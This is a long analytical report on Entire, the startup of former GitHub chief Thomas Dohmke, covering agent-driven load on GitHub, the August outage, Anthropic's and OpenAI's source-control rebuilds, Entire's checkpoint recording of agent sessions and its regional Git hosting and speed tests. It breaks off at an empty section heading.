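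Dohmke concluded that the industry relied on a system "that cannot be retrofitted for what's ahead". He compared the moment to carmakers' switch from craft production to the moving assembly line, and said software needed an assembly line "for the era of agents". Carmakers reorganized the whole factory instead of giving each craftsman a better tool, and Dohmke wants to reorganize software development in the same way, from planning to release. The comparison fits review less well, because every change to a program is different and somebody has to decide whether it is wanted, whereas an assembly line makes many copies of one design.

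In July, Dohmke (2026) predicted in *How Version Control Will Evolve for the Agent Boom* that Git would last another 20 years. He blamed hosting platforms for steering developers into centralized systems, even though every Git clone is a full copy that could live anywhere. He wrote that fleets of agents using these systems would face rate limits, outages and slowdowns. He wanted repositories to exist "in as many places as possible", which would also give companies "digital sovereignty" by letting them keep code in their own region. Two days later, in a press release from Entire, he called centralized Git hosting "a fundamental constraint".

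The October post was about code review. In Cornelißen's summary, when agents comment on each other's work, the person who has to approve a merge finds nothing useful on the pull request page. According to Bishop, Entire's solution is to have agents score each change so that developers can merge without reading every line.

Each post focused most on the problem that Entire's newest product addressed. The February product saved agent sessions, the July product copied repositories to several regions, and the October product replaced the pull request. This pattern is a reason to look for evidence from other sources, though it doesn't make the claims wrong.

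### How much the load grew

GitHub's own counts support Dohmke's argument. On 20 August, Fedorov, GitHub's chief technology officer, reported in *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* (2026) that monthly commits had grown from 1.4 billion in April 2026 to 2.9 billion. In September GitHub counted 7.4 billion. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU cores* (2026) describes that as a sixfold increase in one year.

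If so, GitHub had about 1.2 billion commits in September 2025, and the monthly total grew slowly until April and then fivefold in five months. The exact multiples are doubtful because Codely's *Why GitHub keeps going down lately* (2026) gives a total of about 1 billion commits for all of 2025, less than the implied figure for September alone. The two figures can't be measuring the same thing, but both sources show a steep rise in 2026.

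Coding agents account for much of the growth in pull requests. More than 40 percent of GitHub pull requests in September began as an agent's draft, up from 17 percent in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests Started With an Agent's First Draft* (2026). GitHub counted 110 million of these drafts in September, about six times as many as in March. These figures imply that total pull requests rose from roughly 108 million to at most 275 million a month, and that agent drafts made up more than half of the increase. The true share may be higher, since people can submit an agent's work as their own.

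Companies that host their own Git servers have also seen traffic grow. Datadog, which keeps its main code on GitHub but runs most of its CI on its own GitLab installation, reports that agents helped increase its Git traffic roughly tenfold. Datadog's chief executive has invested in Entire, but the company was describing its own engineering work.

In October 2025 GitHub was planning for ten times its capacity, but by February 2026 it had decided that it needed to design for thirty times, Dolezal notes. That same month, Dohmke wrote that the system was "cracking".

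### The outage of 17 August

On 17 August 2026, a GitHub outage lasting 7 hours and 47 minutes disrupted the website, logins, pull requests, GitHub Actions and Copilot for developers around the world. Actions had also failed in a separate incident eleven days earlier.

*Tough days at GitHub, a continuing series* (Hochstein, 2026) reviews GitHub's technical report on the longer outage. Traffic reached a new peak in GitHub's Central US data center, and a helper program running alongside one of its services hit its limit on simultaneous requests. GitHub's software should have started more copies, but a misconfigured rule monitored only the main service and not the helper's limits. The failure spread until four load balancers, which distribute incoming traffic, could accept no more connections and logins failed. Some Copilot software then kept retrying its failed requests, which added traffic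 while engineers tried to restore the service.

This supports Dohmke's July warning about outages, since a fault in one region of one company's network stopped work worldwide. But in its account, GitHub doesn't blame Git or the way it stores repositories, and storing them differently would not have kept the login system running. A mirror on another company's servers would have let developers keep cloning code, but not review it on GitHub.

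Fedorov acknowledged that growth had put GitHub under pressure, but blamed the outages on its failure to add capacity in time. Alejandro Forero Cuervo, who has written about how Google handles overload, disagreed with this diagnosis. In a comment reproduced in *GitHub Outage* (Tsai, 2026), he argued that every large system runs out of capacity somewhere, and that GitHub should have rejected its least important traffic instead of collapsing. If he is right, a better-designed central service could have survived the same peak in traffic.

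Some critics blame Microsoft, saying GitHub has lost its best engineers and has problems with Azure. *GitHub reliability and scalability* allows that "there may be something in that" but says growth from AI and the amount GitHub gives away free are more obvious causes. Load alone doesn't explain GitHub's record from month to month. Oleksy (2026), in *GitHub availability report*, counted two incidents of degraded performance in September, the month of the 7.4 billion commits, and eight in October.

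There is less evidence that GitHub throttles agents, which was Dohmke's complaint in February. The examples in circulation are about other limits:

- GitHub stopped accepting new Copilot customers for a time because agents' heavy use had broken its economics, according to The Next Web's *Entire launches a distributed Git network built for AI coding agents*. That was presumably about the cost of running AI models, which is separate from hosting Git.
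- Dropbox's *Reducing our monorepo size to improve developer velocity* describes nearing GitHub's hard limit of 100 GB for a repository. Dropbox traced the growth to the way Git compresses files, so another Git host could have had to store the same bloated repository.
- GitHub also limits pull requests, but the June report that Dolezal cites presents this as a way to cut down noise for maintainers. It fits Dohmke's claim about review better than his claim about servers.

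### Scion and Pando

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both replaced the systems that stored their own code. Neither was selling a Git host to the public when it described the work, so their accounts are better evidence than Entire's on whether agents strain the old tools. The two companies disagree about Git, and neither did what Dohmke recommends.

Anthropic (2026) wrote in October that its bottleneck had moved from coding to "developer infrastructure built for human scale", including source control and CI. Dohmke had made a very similar argument in February. Anthropic merged an average of around 2,500 changes a day in May and over 30,000 a day in September, though the September figure looks like a peak. *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's chart, which shows about 17,000 merges a day in early September and a high of 30,401 on 9 September.

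Cloning was an even bigger problem than merging. Anthropic's CI system checks out the code about 25 million times a day, and a compressed working copy is over 25 GB. Downloading it in full every time would move more than 600 petabytes a day.

Anthropic therefore replaced Git with its own system, Scion. The server, instead of each developer's machine, stores and searches the project's history. Each machine downloads only the files it needs, through a regional cache. Anthropic says Scion uses 200 times less processing power and memory than the Git mirrors it replaced, according to Nesbitt (2026) in *This Week in Source Control*. InfoQ's *How Anthropic Redesigned Source Control for AI-Driven Development* (2026) points out that Anthropic gave up the ability to work independently offline in exchange. Willison compared Scion to Subversion, the kind of centralized system that Git was meant to improve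 on.

Anthropic, one of the heaviest users of coding agents, responded by making its source control more centralized than Git. Its experience supports Dohmke's claim that the old tools can't keep up but counts against his proposed solution.

Git may also cope better than Anthropic's case suggests. *An outsider's perspective on Scion and Mononoke*, by typesanitizer, draws on experience on the source control team at the software company Databricks. Databricks serves its CI from fewer than 10 Git mirrors, while Anthropic had several hundred at its peak, Nesbitt reports. Databricks has a smaller repository, with 20 to 50 GB of history on its main branch against almost 100 GB at Anthropic, but that doesn't obviously explain the difference in mirrors. Much of Scion's design already existed in Mononoke, the server Meta built for its own monorepo. Very large codebases had pushed companies toward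 central systems before agents wrote much of the code.

OpenAI (2026) published an account of its system, Pando, on 2 November. Pando keeps Git's commands and protocol and replaces only the server. Git sends data in packfiles, which are compressed bundles of a project's contents, and a server normally assembles a new packfile for each client. Pando instead saves every push as a packfile that never changes and gives later clients a list of saved packfiles to download. A regional cache has the right file more than 99 percent of the time.

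Pando also tracks each branch separately, so two agents pushing at once wait for each other only if they are updating the same branch. But someone reading several branches may see them as they stood at different moments. OpenAI says the median push now takes nearly 80 percent less time. According to PyTorchKR's *OpenAI Pando* (2026), one engineer designed Pando and a team of agents wrote it, and it went from design to production in ten weeks.

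| | Scion (Anthropic) | Pando (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|
| Git | Replaced | Kept, with a new server |
| Who runs the main copy | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Copies close to users | Regional caches | Regional caches |
| Working offline | Given up | Still possible after a clone |
| Reported gain | 200 times less processing power and memory than its Git mirrors | Median push time down by nearly 80 percent |
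| Time taken | Five months, including migration | Ten weeks from design to production |

Pando supports Dohmke's prediction that Git will last. Scion shows that a company can do without Git, at least for its own code, where the company controls every machine that connects. A public host can't easily ask millions of users to give up Git.

Dohmke's word "centralized" can mean that one organization is in charge or that all the traffic goes to one place. Both labs kept one organization in charge and spread the traffic across regions. Entire's October platform does much the same, copying each repository to several regions. The labs' experience therefore supports putting copies of code close to agents, but it gives little support to the "distributed network of many hosts" that Dohmke described in July. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor and runs a competing Git host, argues in *git at any scale*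 that Git makes hosting harder by treating a server's copy of a repository the same as a laptop's.

Dohmke's claim about pull requests in monorepos has better support. Anthropic dropped them too, and by mid-July its own review system, Antique, had almost completely replaced them. GitHub's *Stretching Spokes* (2017) describes how pull requests can require a lot of computing. Each time someone pushed to a project's main branch, GitHub tested whether every open pull request aimed at that branch would still merge. The work was proportional to the number of pushes multiplied by the number of open pull requests, so a project with ten times as many of each would need a hundred times as many tests.

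### GitHub's retrofit

GitHub began publishing details of its rebuild three weeks before Entire opened its platform. In *Building Git infrastructure for agent-scale development*, Celenza (2026) explained on 6 October that writes were accelerating and straining systems that every repository depends on. GitHub is attempting what Dohmke said nobody could do. It says it is rebuilding its Git infrastructure while the service keeps running, so that thousands of agents can push to one repository at once.

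GitHub has always run on more than one machine. GitHub's *Introducing DGit* (2016) described a system that kept three copies of every repository on three different servers. Most repositories now have five copies, two of them on Azure. Azure handled 12 percent of the load on GitHub's platform in May 2026, and by 20 August it handled 58 percent of that load and half of all Git operations.

Nesbitt explains that the busiest repositories were the hardest to move because each push locked the whole repository until its copies in different regions had agreed on the change. A round trip between regions takes 25 milliseconds. If each push holds the lock for at least that long, a repository can accept at most 40 pushes a second, even if every push is to a different branch. That was plenty in 2017, when GitHub's stated aim was "at least a few updates per second" for a repository, but it is a poor fit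 for hundreds of agents that each have their own branch.

GitHub is replacing this lock with one for each branch, much as OpenAI did in Pando. In internal tests, the change let GitHub handle three to four times as many writes. GitHub also plans to keep one of the official copies in object storage, a service for storing large amounts of data cheaply. The servers that answer clone requests then won't need permanent copies of their own, and GitHub can add more servers when demand rises.

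By October, GitHub had copied 99.99999 percent of its repositories to Azure. It has more than a billion repositories and forks, so roughly a hundred remain, and these can't be copied until the new locks are ready. Other parts of the service are further behind. In its availability report for August, GitHub (2026) described moving a third of Actions jobs off an overloaded cluster, which relieved the problem for an estimated three months. It called this "a near-term containment measure, not the finish line".

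The claim "cannot be retrofitted" was therefore too strong for storage. GitHub has changed a basic part of its design without asking developers to move. However, the gain in writes comes from GitHub's own tests, and the service is not yet stable, with eight incidents in October. GitLab is considering a similar change. In June, *Scaling Git* (pks-gitlab, 2026) proposed separating repository storage from the servers that process repositories, but GitLab has not committed to the design.

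Agents also make this kind of rebuilding faster. *Anthropic's Scion* (Newman, 2026) calls Scion a four-year project that Anthropic finished in five months. GitHub has the same kind of tools, so agents are also helping engineers repair the old platforms that Dohmke expects the agent boom to break. GitHub's job is harder than Anthropic's because it has to keep its service running for users during the work.

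Dohmke's claim may be more accurate about how people work on GitHub than about its underlying servers. GitHub has added agents to its existing pages, and by late January 2026 a repository could have a tab listing agent sessions and the commands they ran, but GitHub still organizes the work around pull requests. But Entire's first product also built on an existing system, saving agent sessions on an extra branch of an ordinary Git repository.

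### Where the code is kept

Dohmke's claim about digital sovereignty doesn't depend on agents, because a German company might want its code in Germany whether people or agents write it. Companies with that concern can already run a forge on their own servers, as Datadog does with GitLab, but they have to maintain it themselves.

Choosing a region also gives a company less control than "sovereignty" suggests. The company decides where its data is stored, but the host still operates the machines. Entire is registered in Delaware, and American courts can order American companies to hand over data they store abroad. Dohmke promised in July that the network would "soon" be fully decentralized and open source. If customers could run their own part of it, they would control the machines as well as the location.

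### From "never been stronger" to "cracking"

On 11 August 2025, the day he announced his resignation, Dohmke posted that GitHub "has never been stronger than it is today", according to Neowin. He cited the same totals for repositories, developers and Copilot users as in his farewell letter. Six months later, he wrote on Entire's blog that "the system is cracking".

The two statements can both be true, because the first was about GitHub's size and market position and the second was about whether tools like GitHub's would suit a world where agents write most of the code.

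The technology did change in those six months. The models Dohmke named in February were new, and GitHub had gone from planning for ten times its capacity to planning for thirty times. But most of the growth in commits came after April, so in February he was predicting a crisis more than describing one. His prediction about load held up well.

Much of what Dohmke criticized had not changed, though. Pull requests worked the same way in August 2025, and Git recorded just as little about why people made their changes. He had already predicted the rise of agents in 2024. During his last year in charge, GitHub released an agent that submits its work as a pull request. If that was already the wrong format, few people were in a better position than Dohmke to change it.

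In August 2025 Dohmke was reassuring GitHub's staff and customers, but by February he had investors and a company that would do better if developers thought GitHub was out of date. Each statement suited the job he had at the time, so neither is good evidence by itself about GitHub's condition. He may also have had doubts in August that he could not voice as chief executive. By October, two months after that post, GitHub was planning for a tenfold expansion, so its leaders had probably begun to discuss the problem while he was still one of them.

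## How does Entire record what agents did and why?

Entire records agents' work with an open-source command-line tool it released in February 2026. The tool saves a coding agent's session in the project's own repository and links it to the resulting commit. Entire calls each saved record a checkpoint. By October, the company had built search and a shared memory for agents on top of these records. It advertises several measurements of that system, but none tests whether saved sessions help agents or reviewers work better.

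### From prompt to checkpoint

A developer sets up the tool by running `entire enable` in her project's folder. The command installs small scripts called hooks in both Git and the agent, and these run automatically at certain moments. According to Julien Danjou, a software developer who examined the tool's code soon after its release, the agent's hooks capture what happens during a session and Git's hooks capture what the developer commits.

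She then works with her agent as before. During the session, the tool saves temporary records on "shadow branches", separate from the branch she is working on. If the agent goes wrong, she can use these records to restore both the files and the conversation to an earlier state.

When a developer or her agent commits code, the tool writes a permanent checkpoint. According to Dohmke, it contains the transcript, the prompts, the files the agent touched and its tool calls (its uses of other programs, such as a test runner). It also records the number of tokens used, the pieces of text that AI models process and AI companies charge for. *The Entire CLI* (Scarlett, 2026), written for Entire, adds that a checkpoint marks which lines the agent wrote and which the developer edited. Developers can also have Claude write a short summary of each session.

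In February, Dohmke wrote that the tool associates each checkpoint with the commit's hash. Developers often rewrite recent commits, for example to correct a message or combine several commits into one, and every rewrite produces a new hash, so a hash alone would be an unreliable link. The tool therefore gives each checkpoint its own 12-character ID and adds a line such as "Entire-Checkpoint: a3b2c4d5e6f7" to the end of the commit message. That line normally stays in the message when the hash changes. However, according to the *Checkpoints* page of Entire's documentation, GitLab by default drops such lines when it combines the commits in a merge request, which breaks the link unless the team changes a setting.

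Entire stores the checkpoints on a separate branch, `entire/checkpoints/v1`, and pushes it automatically whenever the developer pushes her code. It never adds commits to her working branch. If Entire misses a session, or if she used the agent for research that changed no files, she can attach that session to her latest commit.

### A retry limit, questioned months later

Dolezal gives the example of an agent that changes how a service retries failed requests. Dolezal points out that someone who can't tell why the agent changed the retry limit needs the instructions and test results behind the edit.

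Suppose an online shop's program tries to reach a payment server up to three times, two seconds apart, and drops the order if every attempt fails. In March, a developer tells Claude Code that the shop loses orders whenever the payment server restarts, which takes 20 seconds. The agent proposes saving failed orders and sending them later. She rejects this because the shop has nowhere to save them yet. The agent then raises the limit from 3 attempts to 12, so the program keeps trying for 22 seconds. It runs the tests and commits the change with the message "Raise retry limit".

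In September, a colleague notices that the program keeps contacting a payment server that is down, and he wants to change the limit back to 3. Git's `blame` command shows him which commit last changed the line, who made it and when. The commit shows only that a 3 became a 12, so without a checkpoint he would have to find the developer and hope she remembers why. With a checkpoint, he can follow the ID in the commit message to the session and read about the 20-second restart and the rejected alternative. He can then check whether the server still takes that long to restart.

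He would have learned most of this faster from a commit message that read "Payment server takes 20 seconds to restart." Checkpoints help most when nobody wrote such a message, which is probably common when agents produce most of the commits. Scarlett argues that when a program fails and an on-call engineer has to fix it, "the agent wrote it that way" doesn't explain the failure.

Similarly, GitHub's Copilot cloud agent puts a link to its session logs in every commit message, Dolezal notes. Entire's checkpoints, however, record work by agents from many companies, and a team can keep them if it moves its repository to another host.

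### From saved sessions to shared memory

In July, Entire announced Entire Blame, which shows the session, prompt and decision behind a line of code. The colleague in the example could type `entire why` with the file name and line number to go straight to the March prompt. Another command, `entire blame`, shows which lines of a file came from checkpoints and can list the agent, model and author for each. Entire still described both commands as experimental in a later version of the README, the introductory page published with the tool's code.

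These commands only help someone who already knows which line to ask about. Entire also offers a single search across repositories, commits and agent sessions, which both people and agents can use. The colleague could search for "payment server restart" and find the session without knowing which file it changed.

By October, Entire was calling its session log "Continuous Memory", according to Cornelißen. Two open-source extensions let agents consult the log. One, entire-graph, maps the structure of the code. The other, entire-brain, attaches past sessions to that map, so an agent can look up why a piece of code is written the way it is and what broke the last time someone reworked it. A team can also store this memory centrally with Entire so that all its members can use it.

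According to Entire's README (2026), entire-graph maps source code by breaking it into parts such as functions and classes and recording 30 kinds of relation between them, including which function calls which. It uses no AI model, and the same commit always produces the same map. Before changing the retry function, an agent could use the map to find the other parts of the shop's program that rely on it. Entire recommends running the tests first when many parts depend on a function, but cautions that the program's counts of these parts are estimates.

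### Which agents can it record?

At its release, the tool worked with two agents, Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI. The README now lists eight: Claude Code, Codex, Copilot CLI, Cursor, Factory AI Droid, Gemini CLI, OpenCode and, as a preview, Pi. The tool can record Copilot in a terminal, through Copilot CLI, but not in code editors or on GitHub's website, so it misses Copilot's cloud agent.

Outside developers can add more agents by writing plugins. Entire has announced plugins for Kiro and Amp, and in August it added Oh My Pi and a preview for Kilo Code, according to Plushcap's *August 2026 Summaries* (2026), which condenses companies' blog posts. Entire advertises on its home page that it "Works with any agent", but an agent without built-in support works only if somebody has written a plugin for it.

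The records also vary in completeness. An agent often hands part of a job to subagents, which it starts and supervises. According to Plushcap, at the end of August the tool kept full subagent records for Claude Code and Droid, but for Codex and Cursor it kept records only of subagents that changed files. If a Codex subagent had read the payment server's manual and recommended 12 retries without changing any files, the checkpoint would not have included that subagent's transcript.

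### Do the records deliver the promised benefits?

In February, Dohmke promised that agents would stop repeating mistakes developers had corrected in earlier sessions and would waste fewer tokens, and that reviews would go faster because reviewers could see the intent behind a change. On 6 July, he still called his view of session logs a "hypothesis" and wrote that agents "can stop repeating mistakes". Two days later, in Entire's press release, he said that "agents stop repeating mistakes" and that review becomes "far faster". He gave no figures for these benefits on any of the three occasions. Redmond Channel Partner and Cornelißen described the tool but did not test it.

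Entire does advertise figures for related features:

- **Token spending:** In Entire's *Overview* of entire-graph, the company claims savings of "up to 71%". It doesn't explain how it measured this, and "up to" describes the best case.
- **A single lookup:** Entire asked five questions about a central part of the database program Redis. Answering them took about 2,300 tokens with entire-graph, compared with about 654,000 for reading all 23 files that mention that part, or 283 times as many. Agents usually search files and read only the relevant passages, so the real saving would be smaller. For less widely used parts of a program, Entire itself puts the reduction in single digits.
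- **Accuracy:** In Entire's own test on 21 repositories, entire-graph answered 265 of 283 questions correctly (94 percent), and a competitor, codebase-memory-mcp, answered 191 (68 percent). The questions had fixed answers, such as where the code defines a function. Entire has published its test program, so others can repeat its measurements.
- **Memory:** Entire reports 94.74 percent accuracy on 1,540 questions from LoCoMo, a public test of how well AI systems remember long conversations. The conversations in LoCoMo are everyday chats, which differ a lot from coding sessions.

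The entire-graph results would be the same in a repository with no checkpoints. Entire could test Dohmke's claim directly by giving an agent the same tasks with and without access to past sessions, then counting repeated mistakes and tokens used. It could test the claim about review by timing reviewers with and without checkpoints. Entire's announcements of these features report neither experiment.

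Old sessions could make an agent worse. *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem* (Bronsdon, 2026) cites a study in which the facts changed after an agent had stored them. An agent with append-only memory, which adds new records without removing old ones, then scored 0.21, while an agent with no memory scored 0.31. The study did not test Entire, whose search may be better at favoring recent records. However, Dohmke described the checkpoint branch as an "append-only audit log", so Entire could have a similar problem. For example, if the payment server now restarts in three seconds, an agent that finds and trusts the March session will keep a retry limit the shop no longer needs.

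A transcript may be longer than the code change it explains. Reading the original prompt or a summary could save reviewers time, but reading whole sessions would probably add to their work.

### Does this need a company?

Many programmers doubted that it did. On Hacker News, a discussion site popular with developers, one commenter joked in February that investors were paying for Dohmke's contacts at Microsoft and that the product was an afterthought.

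Another Hacker News commenter said they already did what Checkpoints does. Someone asked in reply how well that person could get a large company to require the method for 5,000 employees, which is what such funding rounds are usually about. A third commenter wasn't convinced that Entire had solved that problem either. To enforce the practice, a company would have to reject any push without a checkpoint, and the commenter found Entire's storage "a bit clunky" for that.

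In *Agent-Written Code Needs More Than Git*, Danjou described writing a simple hook that links each commit to the ID of its Claude Code session, so one developer can build the basic link alone. But he called his version "duct tape" because it didn't save transcripts, track who wrote which lines or handle work spread over several sessions. He thought Entire was trying to fill exactly those gaps.

Other companies had the same idea. On 29 January, twelve days before Entire's launch, Cognition (2026) described Agent Trace, which also links code changes to the conversations behind them. In April, GitButler's Scott Chacon, posting on Hacker News as schacon (2026), wrote that his company was leading talks with several other companies on a shared standard for attaching such information to code. Entire would lose little direct revenue from a standard, since it already gives its recording tool away.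 But a standard would make it easier for GitHub and others to offer the same records, and Entire would have to win customers with its search, memory and hosting.

### Who can read the prompts?

Anyone who can read a repository can also read the checkpoints stored in it, so everyone can read the checkpoints in a public repository. Developers may paste things into prompts that they would never put in code, such as a customer's complaint with a name and address, or an error log containing a password.

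The tool looks for passwords, access keys and similar secrets and removes them before it writes a checkpoint. On its home page, Entire promises that "Sensitive data never leaves your machine." In its README, it more cautiously calls the removal "best-effort" and tells developers not to push shadow branches, which may contain the original text. Cornelißen reports that Entire's security documentation calls the feature only a safety net and recommends private repositories for customer data. The cautious version is more believable, because software can recognize many access keys by their format but can't reliably tell that a sentence about an unannounced product is confidential.

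A leak would also be hard to reverse. An ordinary clone copies every branch, so colleagues may have the prompts on their own machines after a push. Deleting the branch from the server doesn't remove those copies, so a developer who leaked a password should change it.

Teams can reduce the risk by adding their own rules for what to remove, turning off the automatic push of session records, or sending checkpoints to a separate private repository. The last option suits open-source projects that want public code and private prompts, although outsiders then can't read the reasons for a change. Entire's documentation says that only GitHub can host this separate repository, even though Entire competes with GitHub. When someone contributes from a fork, the tool sends their sessions to the fork instead of the project's private repository. This keeps contributors from handing over their prompts by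 accident, but it leaves gaps in the project's session records.

### What a transcript can leave out

AI models can do some of their reasoning without writing it down, so even a complete transcript may not show everything that shaped an agent's code. A checkpoint is a more reliable record of what the developer asked and which commands the agent ran than of why the agent made a choice. The colleague investigating the retry limit can trust that the developer mentioned a 20-second restart. If the agent wrote that it chose 12 to outlast the restart, he can check whether 12 retries would take longer than 20 seconds, though he can't be sure that this was the agent's full reason.

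## How did Entire go from copying GitHub repositories to hosting code itself?

Entire became a code host in three steps. In February 2026, it released a tool that worked on top of GitHub. On 8 July, it opened a waitlisted preview that kept copies of GitHub repositories in several parts of the world. On 26 October, it let anyone sign up and began hosting repositories itself. Dohmke had planned to host code from the start. He has yet to deliver the decentralized, open-source network he promised in July. Entire claims to be up to 89 times faster than its competitors, but that figure comes from its own test, which simulated a load that few teams produce today.

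### A staged plan

Dohmke said on launch day that Entire's platform would host code, but the February product left users' code where it was already hosted. Some press reports said that Entire wasn't competing with GitHub for hosting, which was true only of that product.

The July preview still depended on GitHub. It offered mirrors, which are synchronized copies of repositories whose originals stay there. Existing users got access first, and new users joined a waitlist so that Entire could watch the load as it let them in. An organization could mirror at most 10 repositories during the preview, according to Entire (2026). *Entire launches distributed Git network for AI agents* (Mitchell, 2026) described the network as an alternative layer and not an immediate replacement for existing hosts. *Ex-GitHub chief's Entire opens distributed Git network for the AI agent era* (Riley, 2026) reported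 that Entire would add its own hosting in the coming months.

*Introducing Distributed Git Hosting* (Dohmke, 2026) ended with a list of what Entire would build next, with hosting for public and private repositories at the top and a new review process at the bottom. Entire released both in October and named the review process Trails. According to Entire's press release, July's push test had used "native" repositories, meaning those Entire hosts itself. The server could therefore already host code in July, more than three months before customers could use it that way.

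Starting with mirrors was also safer. If Entire damages a mirror, GitHub still has the original, but a native repository is itself the main copy. Five days after the preview opened, Entire listed fixes for pushes that crashed and for maintenance jobs that could remove data another operation still needed. Any new storage system is likely to have faults like these, and they do less harm while GitHub holds the originals. Dohmke has not given this as his reason for starting with mirrors, and he may have cared more that a team could try one without moving its code.

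On 17 August, Entire (2026) was still telling users that GitHub "stays the source of truth". Ten weeks later, it was competing directly with GitHub. Entire's product had changed a great deal, but the change followed the list Dohmke had published in July.

The network grew more slowly than the product. It started with regions in the United States, the European Union and Australia, and Entire added India before the end of July. In October, Entire still listed the same four regions as available, although its home page also showed Singapore and São Paulo.

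### Where a clone comes from and where a push goes

Dohmke describes Entire's server software, EntireDB, as having two layers. A global control plane tracks users, their permissions, and which cluster, or group of servers, holds each repository. Regional data planes store the code. A company can therefore keep its code in Frankfurt, but the global control plane still records that the repository exists and who may open it.

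Within a region, EntireDB copies every write to several availability zones, which are separate sites close enough together to work as one service. If a server drops out or falls behind, it gets what it missed from the others. An early version sent more than it needed to during these repairs, and in one test an update cut the number of stored objects sent from 92 to 6.

Suppose an online shop keeps its code on GitHub and runs its coding agents in Frankfurt. An administrator of the shop's GitHub account installs Entire's app and gives it access to the repository. A developer then mirrors the repository in one or more regions, and each copy has its own address. When an agent clones the Frankfurt copy, it downloads the code from Entire, so the download doesn't count against GitHub's rate limits.

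When someone pushes to a mirror, Entire forwards the new commits to GitHub, which applies the shop's usual permissions, branch rules and required checks, as Entire's *Mirrors in CLI* explains. Pushing through a mirror is therefore only as fast as GitHub allows. During a GitHub outage, the agents can still clone from the mirror, but they can't push to it.

Entire gets around this by letting agents push to branches whose names start with `entire/unmirrored/`. It keeps these branches in the region that received them and doesn't forward them, so agents can push during an outage and GitHub's limits don't apply. When the work is ready, a developer or agent pushes it again under an ordinary branch name, and it goes to GitHub. But Entire doesn't back up the unmirrored branches or copy them to its other regions, so they are a poor place for work that isn't saved elsewhere.

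If the shop moves its repository to Entire, GitHub is no longer involved. The repository has one primary cluster, and the shop can add copies, called mirrors, in other regions. Entire's example is a repository with its primary region in Ohio and mirrors in Sydney, Frankfurt and Mumbai. Presumably the primary cluster keeps the authoritative version and the mirrors update to match it.

In Git, a branch is a pointer to its latest commit, and a push is a request to move that pointer on the server. EntireDB moves the pointer only if it is still where the sender last saw it, a check called compare-and-set. If two agents push to the same branch at once, the server accepts one push, and the other agent has to fetch that work and try again. Agents that push to different branches don't have this conflict.

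| | Mirror of a GitHub repository | Unmirrored branch | Native repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the original | GitHub | Entire, in one region | Entire, in the primary region |
| Where a clone comes from | The chosen region | The region that received the branch | The chosen region |
| Where a push goes | Through Entire to GitHub | That region only | Entire |
| Copies in other regions | Optional | None | Optional |
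| During a GitHub outage | Clone only | Clone and push | Clone and push |

Agents don't automatically get the nearest copy, even though proximity is one of the network's main selling points. When a developer clones a repository with copies in several regions, Entire asks her to choose one. A program running without a terminal can't answer, so Entire sends it to the primary cluster if the repository is native. If the repository is a GitHub mirror, Entire tries Ohio and reports an error if there is no copy there. The shop's agents in Frankfurt could therefore clone across the Atlantic unless someone names the right cluster or adds the `--nearest` option, which measures the distance first.

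Mirrors also don't support Git LFS, an extension that stores large files such as videos outside the ordinary history, so cloning a project that uses it can fail. Entire updates its list of who may use a mirror only once an hour, so someone who loses access on GitHub might still be able to read the mirror for a while.

Any signed-in Entire user can read a public native repository, but only people with permission can push to it. A team can also block all direct pushes to a branch, so that the branch changes only when Entire performs a merge. With a mirror, the team sets such rules on GitHub instead.

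### Distributed, but not yet decentralized

Developers share Entire's regional clusters, and programs that don't choose a cluster for a GitHub mirror all use the same one in Ohio. Kelly was therefore mistaken in reporting in October that, because of Entire's distributed server, "every developer has their own dedicated server". Kelly may have been thinking of the full copy of a repository that every Git user keeps on their own machine, but GitHub's users have that too.

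Entire's network is distributed across machines in many places, but it isn't decentralized, because one company runs the service and its global control plane. Entire doesn't seem to own the data centers, since its clusters have names such as "aws-us-east-2" and "aws-eu-central-1", after Amazon's cloud regions in Ohio and Frankfurt.

In July, Dohmke promised to decentralize the network and release its code "in the coming months", and to let customers run their own nodes. By October, Entire's home page was prematurely advertising "a decentralized network". Entire's command guide does mention clusters that belong to "another federation", which suggests that the software can already handle networks with separate login systems. But an outside organization would need the server software before it could run one.

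Entire has released several programs related to its server, including its command-line tool, a repository synchronizer called git-sync, and the speed test behind its performance claims. On 20 July, Entire (2026) announced that it had also released go-nuts, a toolkit for passing messages between services. Its July newsletters list EntireDB separately from the open-source projects, and there is no sign that Entire has published EntireDB's code since. Customers therefore can't host a node themselves, and outsiders can't examine how the server protects customers' code.

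### What Entire measured in July

Entire published three speed tests with the July preview. Each used a single repository and simulated clients, which are programs that imitate many agents working at once.

| Test | Simulated clients | What each client did | Duration | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 200 | Made shallow clones from Frankfurt, Paris, London or Dublin | About 3 minutes | About 570,000 an hour |
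| Push | 128 | Pushed 1 to 10 files of 2 KB each to its own branch | 2 minutes | 586 a second |
| Mixed | 128 | Made a shallow clone, pushed five times and repeated | Not given | About 470 operations a second |

The clients made roughly 28,500 clones in three minutes, or about 158 a second, and the hourly figure assumes that the server could have sustained that rate. A shallow clone downloads recent commits without the full history, so it downloads much less data than an ordinary clone of an old project. Shallow clones are a fair choice for this test because an agent with one small task often doesn't need the full history. All the clients were in Western Europe, and 40 percent were in Frankfurt, where Entire has a cluster. An agent in a region without a copy of the repository would wait longer.

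The push test involved about 70,000 pushes, each with at most 20 KB of files. That size is realistic for small edits, but the test doesn't show how the server handles large ones. Entire described the result as 586 pushes a second "to a single repository or branch", but each agent had its own branch. The test therefore supports the claim only for a repository, because agents sharing a branch would have had to wait for each other or retry.

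Dohmke attributes the speed in the push test to unmirrored branches, and according to the press release, Entire used native repositories. In either case, the server did not have to forward anything to GitHub. Most customers could not get this speed in normal use in July, because ordinary pushes to a mirror still went to GitHub. Entire (2026) clarified on 27 July that the push test used a native repository and that mirrors speed up cloning and pulling.

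If the agents kept to the pattern, about 78 of the 470 operations each second in the mixed test were clones and 392 were pushes. Entire reported a median response time of 50 to 60 milliseconds, but at 470 operations a second, each of the 128 agents would finish one about every 270 milliseconds. Either the agents spent most of their time preparing the next request, or some requests took far longer than the median. Slow requests would be the more serious problem, since Entire promises to stop agents from waiting.

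### Why "25x" became 6 times

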